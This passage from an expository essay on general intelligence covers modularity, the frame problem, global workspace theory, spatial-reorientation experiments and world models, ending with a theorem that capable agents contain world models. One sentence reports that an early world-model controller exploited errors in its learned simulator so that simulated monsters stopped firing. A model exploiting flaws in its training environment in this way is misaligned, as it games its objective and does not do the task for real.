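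Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He considers brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

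LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, we don't notice the rest because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems good at chess only compared with other people, and bats navigate by echoes better than we do.

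The sliver is tiny. There are $2^{60}$ combinations of answers to 60 yes-or-no questions, so a rule that assigns a verdict to every combination typically takes about $10^{18}$ bits, whereas a brain has only roughly $10^{14}$ connections between its cells. But nearly all of those rules are patternless tables that no one has any reason to learn, so failing to learn them is a poor objection to calling people general. Chess and echolocation are better objections, because both have plenty of structure and people remain bad at them after years of practice. Hassabis can answer that people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, which includes what people can do with tools, much as some of Astra's scores include what it can do with a harness.

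The two sides differ largely over how much time and memory to allow. If these are unlimited, an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but someone still has to supply its programs. Hassabis's argument therefore depends on his claim about learning, which doesn't follow from being a Turing machine. If time and memory are limited, every system is specialised, and the useful question is how wide a range of tasks it can learn within those limits.

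Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to outdo people at anything they can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, an idea close to Chollet's. They favour learned world models as a way to build it, for reasons covered in section 7. They also say that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, since a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on one task. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem for this, but the theorem isn't about how to divide resources, and they acknowledge that related tasks can help each other. Their definition also requires a system that could learn either task, which is most of what Hassabis means by general. It doesn't specify which tasks are useful, and overall learning speed can't be measured without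 a list of tasks.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much bolder claim for people than Hassabis does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls them "universal explainers", who could in principle understand anything that can be understood. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation, so on his view a cleverer being could have more speed or memory, which we can add with computers, but could not grasp explanations that we could never understand.

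The step from computing to explaining is doubtful. A computer running a chess program has universal hardware, yet it will never explain an eclipse, because its program doesn't look for explanations. Deutsch answers that people can criticise and replace their own ideas, including their ideas about how to think. The success of physics and number theory, which were no use to our ancestors, supports his view. However, we would expect a finite list of successes both from a mind that can explain everything and from one with limits that nobody has reached yet.

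### Adaptation with limited resources

AIXI can consider every hypothesis, which no real system can do. Pei Wang, whose three design strategies are described in section 1, includes this limit in his definition of intelligence as adapting to an environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains this phrase as being finite, open and working in real time. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, has limited memory, may get a kind of call nobody planned for, and must send the ambulance before considering every route. AIXI would not count as intelligent on this definition, because its resources are unlimited.

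Legg and Hutter quote an early version of Wang's definition and reject its condition that resources be limited. They argue that mentioning limits is superfluous if they are unavoidable, and that it would be odd to deny that machines were intelligent because they ran on a newly discovered, vastly more powerful kind of computer. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. These are good reasons to leave resource limits out of the definition. But Wang's condition draws attention to a problem AIXI never faces, that of deciding which few possibilities are worth considering. Much of what we admire in a good dispatcher is skill at making that choice.

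Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also treats intelligence as adaptation, and describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. He groups the ways of making systems more intelligent into adding resources, preferring simple forms, and preferring weak constraints. The last is his own proposal. On the Monday when the bridge closed, "everyone crosses by the north bridge" and "vehicles cross by the north bridge" both fit the facts. The first rule is slightly simpler, but the second is a weaker constraint because it leaves pedestrians free, and it is still correct on Thursday when the footway opens.

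*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives a formal result behind this preference. Suppose a policy is correct so far, and the task then grows to include some new correct answers from among $u$ unseen ones. If every set of new answers is equally likely and the policy permits $p$ of the unseen ones, it remains correct with probability

$$\frac{2^{p}}{2^{u}}$$

With ten unseen answers, a policy that permits eight has a 1 in 4 chance of success, and one that permits five has a 1 in 32 chance. The formula doesn't penalize permitting a wrong answer, so the advantage of weak constraints depends on counting success this way. This advantage also depends on how one lists the possible answers, much as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on the reference machine.

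### What "general" can still mean

No machine can solve every well-defined problem, because none can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. We could consider only a class of problems that some machine can solve completely, but Majumdar (2026) objects in *The Relativity of AGI* that the claim of full generality would then get all its content from the choice of class. No learner can outperform other learners on average over all conceivable worlds. The ability to run any program is too common to be what people mean by general intelligence.

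A more modest sense of "general" survives all these objections. A system is general to the extent that it can learn many different kinds of regularity across some stated range of environments, from limited experience and with limited computing power. Anyone who calls a system general in this sense has to specify the range, as with Dhar and colleagues' formula, and also what the system starts with. The range can be the tasks that people can learn. That use of the word is harmless if the speaker states the range, though Goldfeder and colleagues call it inconsistent. In this sense, people are highly specialised relative to the set of all computable functions, but very general compared with any other animal.

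A system could be general in this sense and still keep its knowledge of different subjects separate, as the switchboard does. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up a system's scores from different environments, so connecting subjects raises the total only where a single environment requires it, as the city did on the Tuesday of the exam.

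## Reasoning that can draw on everything one knows

A system that has learned about both exams and ambulances may still be unable to use what it knows about exams to answer a question about ambulances. René Descartes thought this kind of limit would always distinguish a machine from a person. In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines made to look and act like people. They would be unable to respond sensibly to everything said to them, and although they might do some things better than we do, they would fail at others. Reason, he wrote, is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each act. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

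Descartes was wrong that a machine needs a different arrangement of parts for each task. A computer runs every program on the same hardware, and a short program can cover a huge number of cases, as the one for addition in section 2 does. But his contrast still holds if we apply it to information, because two programs can run on the same chip without sharing any. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked which parts of the human mind are like Descartes's special arrangements and which are like his universal instrument.

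### Modules and central thought

Fodor called the special arrangements modules. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. A module draws conclusions from its input and that database, and has no access to anything else the person knows, however useful. Fodor called this informational encapsulation. His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. One line still looks longer even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Fodor thought encapsulation made sense for perception, because perception has to be fast and because an animal that saw whatever it expected or wanted to see would not survive long.

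The switchboard's specialists are modules in this sense. On Wednesday the contract specialist gave bad advice because the engineers' new estimate was in another specialist's database.

Fodor believed that the higher a mental process is, the more it depends on "the integration of information across superficially dissimilar domains". He described thinking as isotropic and Quinean.

Thought is isotropic if any fact may turn out to bear on any question. Suppose the baker must report to the bank if the disruption is likely to last more than a month. The engineers are filling the crack with a resin that won't set below five degrees, and the forecast is for a long cold spell. The weather then bears on the loan because it could delay the repair past a month, although whoever wrote the contract never thought about weather. Fodor's example was that our botany constrains our astronomy, if only we could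 think of a way to connect them.

Thought is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a belief depends on how well it fits with everything else the thinker believes. Suppose that on Tuesday night someone reports a van on the bridge. An early reopening could explain the sighting, and so could a repair crew's van. But if the bridge has reopened, the engineers' estimate was badly wrong, the barriers that people saw that evening must have gone, and the queue on the north bridge needs some other explanation. A repair van requires no such changes. None of these facts is decisive, since engineers sometimes finish early. The repair van is the better explanation because it fits better with everything else the thinker believes, and nobody can judge that fit from one specialist's data.

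Fodor concluded that no encapsulated system could form beliefs the way people do, so central thought isn't modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes this argument as hard to resist, because it needs only the modest premise that thought is fairly global. The argument is weakest where it compares thought with science. Fodor took the two properties from the way scientists confirm theories, but science has thousands of people, libraries and decades to find connections. A driver choosing a bridge on the way to work may consult very little. The safer conclusion is that no fact is permanently out of reach of a person's thinking, even if most facts go unused most of the time. This still rules out a mind made only of encapsulated systems.

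Perception may also be less sealed than Fodor thought. When experimenters replaced a speech sound with the same cough in different sentences, listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence was about something being on an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange. Fodor accepted such evidence only if the information came from outside the module's own database, changed the perception itself and not just a later judgement, and had its effect in normal conditions. Replacing a sound with a cough arguably fails the last condition. Whether perception is sealed matters little for general intelligence, because a mind with sealed senses can still reason about everything together.

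### The frame problem

If any fact may matter, a thinker has to find the few that do without examining them all. Suppose the city model holds a million facts, and its operator wants to know which pairs could together delay an ambulance. A computer that checked a million pairs a second would need almost six days to check the roughly 500 billion pairs. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take about 5,300 years.

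Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name they borrowed from a narrower difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to describe the effects of actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule is that painting an object changes its colour, and another is that moving it changes its position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, we would expect a blue object in the garden. But the rules prove only that it is in the garden. They leave open whether moving an object changes its colour, so the programmer has to add a rule that it doesn't. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this takes nearly $M \times N$ extra rules, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties would need almost 100,000 rules about what doesn't change.

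The natural remedy is to assume that an action leaves everything unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Ordinary logic can't express this assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Here a new fact may remove one. We would conclude that moving an object leaves its color unchanged, for example, but not if we learned that it was being moved into a pot of paint. Researchers developed logics that allow such exceptions, and by the late 1990s they had more or less solved the narrow problem.

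The wider problem is determining what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it must update its information. The cup has moved but the teapot hasn't, and any spoon in the cup has moved too. Most programs update only what the action directly concerns, which is quick but misses the spoon. If the robot keeps looking for further consequences, it needs some way to determine when it has looked far enough. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

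Rules about relevance don't obviously help, because what is relevant depends on the task. When the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. The robot therefore needs to recognise which situation it is in, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that it can only do so by picking out the relevant features, which requires a still wider context. Fast access to information doesn't solve this either. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to think of searching for those two words together. Similarly, an ambulance dispatcher could easily look up the exam dates, but would find it harder to think of exams in the first place.

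Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophers' versions as only superficially related to the original. Others reply that people are also bad at finding all the relevant facts. Many human dispatchers would miss Tuesday's jam outside the school. Fodor answered that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how people draw the line between what they consider and what they ignore. He is right, but people do draw it well enough to run cities, so the task can't be impossible. It would also be unfair to require a machine to find every relevant fact when no person can.

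The city model partly solves this problem. It records where each vehicle is and when, so checking an ambulance's route only requires looking at what else will be on those streets at those times. That search finds the candidates' cars without comparing ambulances with exams. It stays small because it follows how things affect one another, and most things in a city don't affect most others. But it works only for the kinds of effect that the model represents. If the model contains nothing about how temperature affects repairs, the search will not find the connection between the forecast and the loan.

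A model's categories also matter. Fodor invented a property to show this: a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon to a non-fridgeon. Assuming that most things stay the same is therefore reasonable only if one already sorts the world into sensible categories, which logic doesn't supply.

### Thoughts that recombine

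A thinker can't use a connection between two facts unless it can represent them together. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition of this kind, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that $a$ is $F$, and who also has the idea of being $G$, must be able to think that $a$ is $G$. If they can think about some other thing $b$, they must be able to think that $b$ is $F$ too. Twenty things and thirty properties give 600 such thoughts, and a thinker who meets the condition needs only fifty ideas to have them all. (Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a loan being damp.)

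One of the switchboard's specialists failed this condition on Thursday. Suppose its data include pedestrian-only streets, and bridges that are either open or closed. It has the idea of a bridge and the idea of being pedestrian-only, but it can't combine them, because its builders gave bridges only two possible states. Its stored labels for bridges work only in the combinations its builders expected.

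Evans's generality constraint concerns which thoughts a system can have, while isotropy concerns which ones it can use as evidence. A system might meet the constraint and still never connect the exam to the ambulance, because nothing prompts it to form the thought. It is harder to imagine an isotropic system that fails the constraint, because a system that can use any fact on any question must be able to represent facts from different subjects in a form that lets them combine. The generality constraint is therefore close to a precondition for isotropic thought.

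### Flexible thought without a central reasoner

Some researchers deny that there is a central reasoner. According to the massive modularity hypothesis, specialised mechanisms handle planning and decision-making as well as sight and hearing. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, founders of evolutionary psychology, argued for this from natural selection. Our ancestors repeatedly had to solve certain problems, such as finding food and choosing mates. If a specialised mechanism solves each problem faster and more reliably than a general one, selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms.

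The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who has written the fullest defence of the hypothesis, adds an argument from the frame problem. He argues that a mental process that had to consult everything a person knows would never finish, so each process must be cut off from most of that knowledge. This conclusion is too strong, because a process can have access to every fact while consulting few, just as a reader can borrow any book in a library without reading them all. The evolutionary argument is also inconclusive, since a few general problem-solvers with a store of specialised programs might have served our ancestors just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds little evidence for the hypothesis from brain damage. For example, people who lose the ability to reason about social exchanges tend to have other social difficulties too, which we wouldn't expect if that ability had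 its own module.

Carruthers means something looser by "module" than Fodor did. His essay *Moderately Massive Modularity* allows central modules to take beliefs as input and to produce new beliefs or desires. He later required only that a module lack access to some outside information, whereas Fodor's modules have access to none. The massive modularity hypothesis would be hard to believe without these changes, but they also bring it closer to the view it opposes. If each module can draw on nearly everything a person knows, the two sides disagree mostly about how many reasoners there are.

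Supporters still have to explain how a mind made of specialized modules handles a question that spans several subjects. Fodor objected that only a general, non-modular mechanism could pass each piece of information to the right module. Clark Barrett, an evolutionary anthropologist, answered by comparing modules with enzymes. An enzyme floats among thousands of kinds of molecule and binds to those that fit its shape, without anything having to deliver them. In the same way, all the senses could put their results into one common pool, and each module could act on whatever matched its template and put its own results back. Dan Sperber suggests that modules compete for the mind's limited energy, so that the ones most useful in the current situation do most of the processing.

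According to Carruthers, language can combine the outputs of otherwise unconnected modules in a sentence, because any language has words for every subject and a grammar that joins them regardless of subject. When a person silently rehearses the sentence, all the modules that process incoming speech and its meaning receive it, and their responses can go into the next sentence. On this account, a train of thought that seems to come from a single reasoner is a series of these cycles. Marvin Minsky's society of mind, discussed in section 10, also has no central reasoner.

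### A workspace for sharing information

The psychologist Bernard Baars described a more general mechanism, global workspace theory, in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). In this theory, many specialised processes run at once, outside awareness. Each can produce a message, and the messages compete for a workspace that holds very little at a time. The workspace sends the winning message to all the processes. Those that can use it respond, and their responses compete in the next round. Baars took the idea partly from AI programs of the 1970s, such as the speech recogniser Hearsay-II, whose separate modules communicated through a shared "blackboard". He meant it as a theory of consciousness, but it could be right about how minds share information even if it is wrong about experience.

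Adding a workspace would fix some of the switchboard's faults. On Wednesday the delivery specialist receives the new estimate and posts to the workspace that the bridge will be closed for six weeks. The contract specialist reads this, compares six weeks with a month, and posts that the baker must report to the bank. The owners did not have to build a link between deliveries and contracts, and no part of the system understands both.

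Other faults would remain. On Thursday every specialist would receive the message that the footway is open, but the one that can represent bridges only as open or closed still couldn't use it. The workspace distributes information, but Evans's condition has to hold inside the specialists, or at least between their vocabularies. The workspace could help with Tuesday's jam, but not reliably. The exam specialist could post that forty cars will be outside the school at half past eight, and the ambulance specialist could use that if the message won the competition. On a busy morning it might lose to a hundred others.

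The workspace does make the frame problem easier. Murray Shanahan and Baars argued in 2005 that the specialists can all check at the same time whether a message concerns them, so no single process has to search through everything the system knows. With a thousand specialists, a thousand checks take about as long as one. However, the competition must still let the right message through, and the theory doesn't explain how it would recognise a message whose importance depends on some other fact that isn't in the workspace. (Section 9 covers evidence of a workspace-like structure in language models.)

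### Finding a toy in a room with one blue wall

A series of experiments on how people find their bearings seemed at first to show that humans have a module for this task and that language can overcome it. The research began in 1986, when the psychologist Ken Cheng showed rats food in the corner of a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them, and put them back to find it. The shape of the box narrows the search to two corners, because diagonally opposite corners look alike in shape. If one has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the other. The brightness of the walls and strong smells in the corners distinguished the two, but the rats searched both about equally often.

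Hermer and Spelke (1994), in *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children*, tried much the same thing with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. Each child watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a small room, about four feet by six according to *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*. A parent then covered the child's eyes and slowly turned the child around. In an all-white room, the children divided their searches equally between the two matching corners, since nothing distinguished one from the other. They did the same when one wall was bright blue, while adults went straight to the correct corner. The children could see and remember colours, and used them to find objects that moved around as long as they had not lost their bearings. Apparently, they remembered the colour of the wall, but the process they used to reorient themselves could not draw on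 that memory.

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, suspected that language explains the difference. Children start to find an object to the left or right of a coloured wall at about six, when many of them begin to use the words "left" and "right". Among five- to seven-year-olds, success correlated with producing phrases that used these words, but not with age, vocabulary or non-verbal IQ. The two abilities might just happen to develop at the same time, so Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested adults while another task occupied their language.

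Sixteen students learned to repeat a recording of political newspaper articles, word by word, without pausing. While repeating it, they watched someone hide a bunch of keys in a corner of the room with the blue wall, closed their eyes, and turned around at least ten times. When they then pointed to where they thought the keys were, they divided their choices between the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, as the toddlers had. When the same students did the task in silence, they mostly chose the correct corner. Other students repeated a clapped rhythm instead and did as well as people in silence, although the rhythm was at least as distracting as speech in a separate test of visual search. That test had only five people in each group, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. In further experiments, students who were repeating speech noticed and remembered the colour and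 the shape but did not combine them.

All this fitted Carruthers's view. It suggested that people have a sealed module for geometry, as rats do, and that sentences such as "left of the blue wall" combine the module's output with what people know about colours.

Experiments with young children had given conflicting results, and Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe (2002), in *Children's Use of Landmarks*, identified room size as the variable that nobody had controlled. Newcombe, a developmental psychologist, doubts the modular account. Learmonth, Newcombe and colleagues (2008) studied the effect of room size further in *Why size counts*. According to Lee and Spelke (2010), children rely on shape alone when the room is small (1.2 by 1.8 metres), when the target stands away from the walls, or when they can't move around the whole room. In larger rooms, children well under six use the coloured wall.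 Other animals, which have no language, also show effects of room size. In a square room, whose shape doesn't favour any corner, toddlers of 18 to 24 months used the colours of the walls, though they did only slightly better than chance.

Practice matters too. Rats learn to use cues other than shape with enough training, sometimes hundreds of trials. In 2007 Alexandra Twyman and colleagues reported that four- and five-year-olds used a coloured wall in the small room after only a little practice with coloured walls. A few minutes of practice should not have been enough if the process that restores our bearings had no access to colour.

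The evidence from adults has weakened as well. *Spatial reorientation* (Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues) tested people in a large square room and found that repeating speech did not stop them from using features of the walls. *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2008) re-examined the 1999 result and found that speech had a smaller effect and that a non-verbal spatial task also interfered. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating speech interfered only when the instructions were unclear and there was distracting visual clutter. Nonsense syllables had about the same effect as meaningful prose, which is some evidence against the idea that people use sentences to combine the information.

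One explanation is that people and animals weigh several cues by how useful they tend to be. A coloured wall a metre away is a poor guide to direction because a single step changes its bearing a great deal, while a distant one is much better. Defenders of the module suggest that a child in a large room may simply associate the blue wall with the toy, without ever combining its colour with the shape of the room. That may explain some of the successes, and the dispute continues. But the toddlers' failure in the small room can no longer count as proof that the module is cut off from other information, because one test in one room can't distinguish a system that has no access to a relevant fact from one that gives it too little weight.

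### Answering to one world

A system could connect all its beliefs and still be wrong about nearly everything. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith requires a thinker to have judgement as well, which he contrasts with the "reckoning" that computers do. A thinker with judgement treats its representations as answerable to the world, and gives them up when the world turns out to be different. It also treats the world as one. The engineer's cracked structure, the baker's route and the interruption of trade defined in the bank's contract all describe things happening at the same bridge, so the descriptions can't all be true if they conflict. Smith thought that the AI systems of the time could reckon but lacked judgement.

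It isn't obvious that this goes beyond Fodor's two properties. Suppose someone fills the city model with the details of an invented city. Any fact in it can bear on any question, and the beliefs fit together well, but the city doesn't exist. So reasoning about reality must require more than isotropy and good fit. Fodor could answer that he was describing how people form beliefs from what they perceive, so good fit includes fit with observations. That would rule out the invented city, since one look out of a window would contradict it.

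A stubborn system is a harder case. If a camera shows vans crossing the bridge while the engineers' file lists it as closed, the city model can restore a perfect fit by marking the camera as faulty. If it does the same with the next camera and with a driver's report, its beliefs will still fit together but become less accurate. Fodor's account allows a thinker to reject an observation that fits badly, as people sometimes should. Smith's thinker would take the conflict as a sign that its picture is wrong somewhere and send someone to look. It would also be willing to give up its categories, such as "open or closed" when people start to walk across a bridge that is closed to traffic.

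These habits of checking and revising categories go beyond isotropy, and an observer could test for both. Smith also wants the thinker to care whether it is right. That is harder to use as a criterion, because a system that checked just as thoroughly without caring would behave the same way.

### Marks of a global model

A global model is one connected world model whose parts constrain each other across all subjects. The marks below come in degrees, and they are most informative in combinations that the system's builders did not foresee. As with the blue wall, a failure means more if it persists when the conditions change.

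- After someone tells the system a fact once, its answers change in every subject that the fact affects and stay the same elsewhere.
- Answers that depend on the same fact agree with each other, as the advice about the van and the advice about the loan should.
- The system brings in a relevant fact from another subject when the question doesn't mention it.
- It can represent and use new combinations of familiar ideas, such as a bridge that is open only to pedestrians.
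- It judges a surprising report by its fit with everything else it has to go on, and if it accepts the report, it also corrects the conclusions that depended on the old belief.
- When its information conflicts, it looks for evidence about which part is wrong, and changes its categories if they don't suit what it finds.

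## World models and whether capable agents must have them

The marks at the end of section 6 describe a system that already has a global model. Since 2024, several researchers have used mathematical proofs to try to settle whether a system needs any kind of world model to be good at many things. Their answers depend on how they define a world model and how much the agent must be able to do.

### Three things called a world model

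People use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to models that predict what a system will do next, learned simulators, video generators, and networks that predict observations and actions together. To discuss what capable agents need, we only need to distinguish state representations, predictive models and causal models.

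A state representation records how things are now: the bridge is closed, the vans are on the west side, and one ambulance is on call. Many studies of trained networks look for state representations, for example by searching a game-playing network for the positions of the pieces (section 8). A system could represent the current state completely and still contain nothing about what will happen next.

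A predictive model takes a state and an action and gives probabilities for the next state. For example, it might assign a 60 per cent chance that an ambulance taking the north bridge at half past eight will reach the hospital within fifteen minutes. A system can predict where a whole plan would lead by applying the model repeatedly.

A causal model also represents what depends on what. Since the closure, the baker's vans have left early and the north bridge has been congested. A system that has recorded only this correlation might predict congestion whenever the vans leave early. A causal model represents the closure as the cause of both, so it would not predict that sending the vans out early on a normal day would congest the bridge. Such a model might answer both kinds of "what if" question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes. Interventional questions concern what would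 happen if someone did a certain thing, while counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in one particular case, such as whether Tuesday's ambulance would have got through if the exam had been on Wednesday.

### From mental models to learned simulators

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the brain carries a "small-scale model" of external reality. An animal with such a model could try out actions in its head and avoid the dangerous ones. Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). On his account, someone who hears that the bakery is west of the school and the school is west of the hospital pictures the three in a row. They can then see that the bakery is west of the hospital, without using a rule of logic about "west of".

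In AI, the idea developed mainly within reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions bring rewards, and that it needs a lot of experience to do so. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do. In Dyna, an early design that Richard Sutton published in 1991, the agent uses each real experience to improve both its policy and its model, then practices further by trying actions inside the model.

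The 2018 paper *World Models*, by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, revived interest in such models. One network compressed the frames of a video game, another predicted the next compressed frame from the player's action, and a small controller learned to dodge fireballs inside these predictions. The controller could then play the real game. Early versions of it exploited errors in the predictions by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing.

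Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a complete agent built around a world model. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores them. The actor revises the sequence until the predicted cost is low, carries out the first step, and starts again. LeCun wants the model to predict a summary of the future and leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a street. He calls this type of model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

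An agent of this design could plan for a goal it had never practised, so LeCun, who denies that any intelligence is general, expects world models to let machines adapt quickly. He also proposed a single world model that a module called the configurator adjusts to each task, so that what the agent learns in one task can help in others. His design resembles the city model in that respect.

By late 2026 learned world models worked well in some areas. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey, describes the Dreamer agents, which learn to play games and control machines by practising in situations that their own models predict. DeepMind's MuZero became superhuman at several games without being given the rules, using a model that predicts only what matters for planning. Meta's V-JEPA 2 helps robots plan, Google DeepMind's Genie generates environments that a user can act in, and NVIDIA's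 Cosmos simulates physical scenes. Small errors still add up when a model predicts many steps ahead, and skills learned in simulation often transfer badly to real machines. Researchers also build world models for driving, medical images and finance, but the survey describes these research communities as working largely in isolation. None of the systems above was built to connect knowledge of areas as different as streets, exam rules and loan contracts.

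### The world as its own best model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued against building models at all in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He thought the world is its own best model. A stored model takes effort to build and soon goes out of date, whereas a robot can find the wall by looking. His robots had layers of simple behaviour that connected sensors to motors. One layer made the robot avoid obstacles, another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. One robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from the laboratory's offices without a map.

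The closed bridge partly supports Brooks, because a contract specialist that checked with the engineers each time would not have given Wednesday's bad advice. But looking shows only how things are now. An ambulance driver who relies on looking won't discover the jam outside the school until they are in it. Brooks could answer that a driver who has met enough jams learns to avoid schools in the morning without predicting anything. Model-free agents have since learned a wide range of tasks in roughly this way. The harder question is whether an agent with enough such habits would contain a model that nobody had put there.

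Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The response could be the same for every state, so a heater that stays on in all weather would count as a model of the weather.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

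Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more convincing theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent about its goals can use its choices alone to work out how its environment behaves.

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change and don't depend on earlier states or actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.

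The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of $n$ simple goals in a fixed order, where $n$ is its depth. A composite goal offers a choice between sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes several steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

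The agent is a policy that takes the goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. It can be imperfect, with a failure rate of $\delta$, which means that for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

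To find a probability, the questioner gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose an ambulance at the north bridge has a 0.3 chance of a clear run each time it takes the river road. The agent must make the trip ten times, returning to the bridge after each one. It meets the goal if it starts by switching on its lights and at most $r$ of the ten runs are clear, or if it starts by sounding its siren and more than $r$ are clear. It can't influence how the runs turn out, so its first action is in effect a bet on whether more than $r$ will be clear.

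The questioner sets this goal for each value of $r$ from 0 to 10. When $r$ is 2, the chance of at most two clear runs is 0.38 and the chance of more than two is 0.62, so a perfect agent sounds the siren. When $r$ is 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it switches on the lights instead. The agent changes its bet at 3, so the questioner adds 0.5 to 3 and divides by 11, one more than the number of trips, to get an estimate of 0.32. A less reliable agent, with a $\delta$ of 0.4, could bet wrongly when $r$ is 2, which would make the estimate 0.23. The questioner can make these estimates without asking for a probability or seeing the trips.

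Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete predictive model. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When $P$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 10, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/8.1}$, or about 0.25. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, a range too wide to be much use. When $n$ is 101, the error is at most about 0.07.

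| True probability | Failure rate | Depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Handling longer series of sub-goals can make up for a low success rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must still have an accurate model in its policy if it keeps up that rate over series of 901 sub-goals. But as the last row shows, an event that happens once in a hundred tries may be missing from the recovered model altogether, because the possible error is larger than the event's probability. The agent therefore doesn't have to be right about rare events, such as a crack in the city's main bridge.

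### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at a depth of 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no other method would do better. An agent whose goals must all be met by the next state needs only to pick the action most likely to work. If one road is clear 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the agent takes the first, as it would if the figures were 30 and 20. Even if the agent is perfect, its choices reveal nothing about how large the probabilities are.

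Brooks's early robots were close to this case, since each layer mostly responded to what the sensors were detecting at that moment. The theorems are therefore compatible with his success, but they count against the hope that agents built the same way will reach distant goals without containing any information about how the world behaves.

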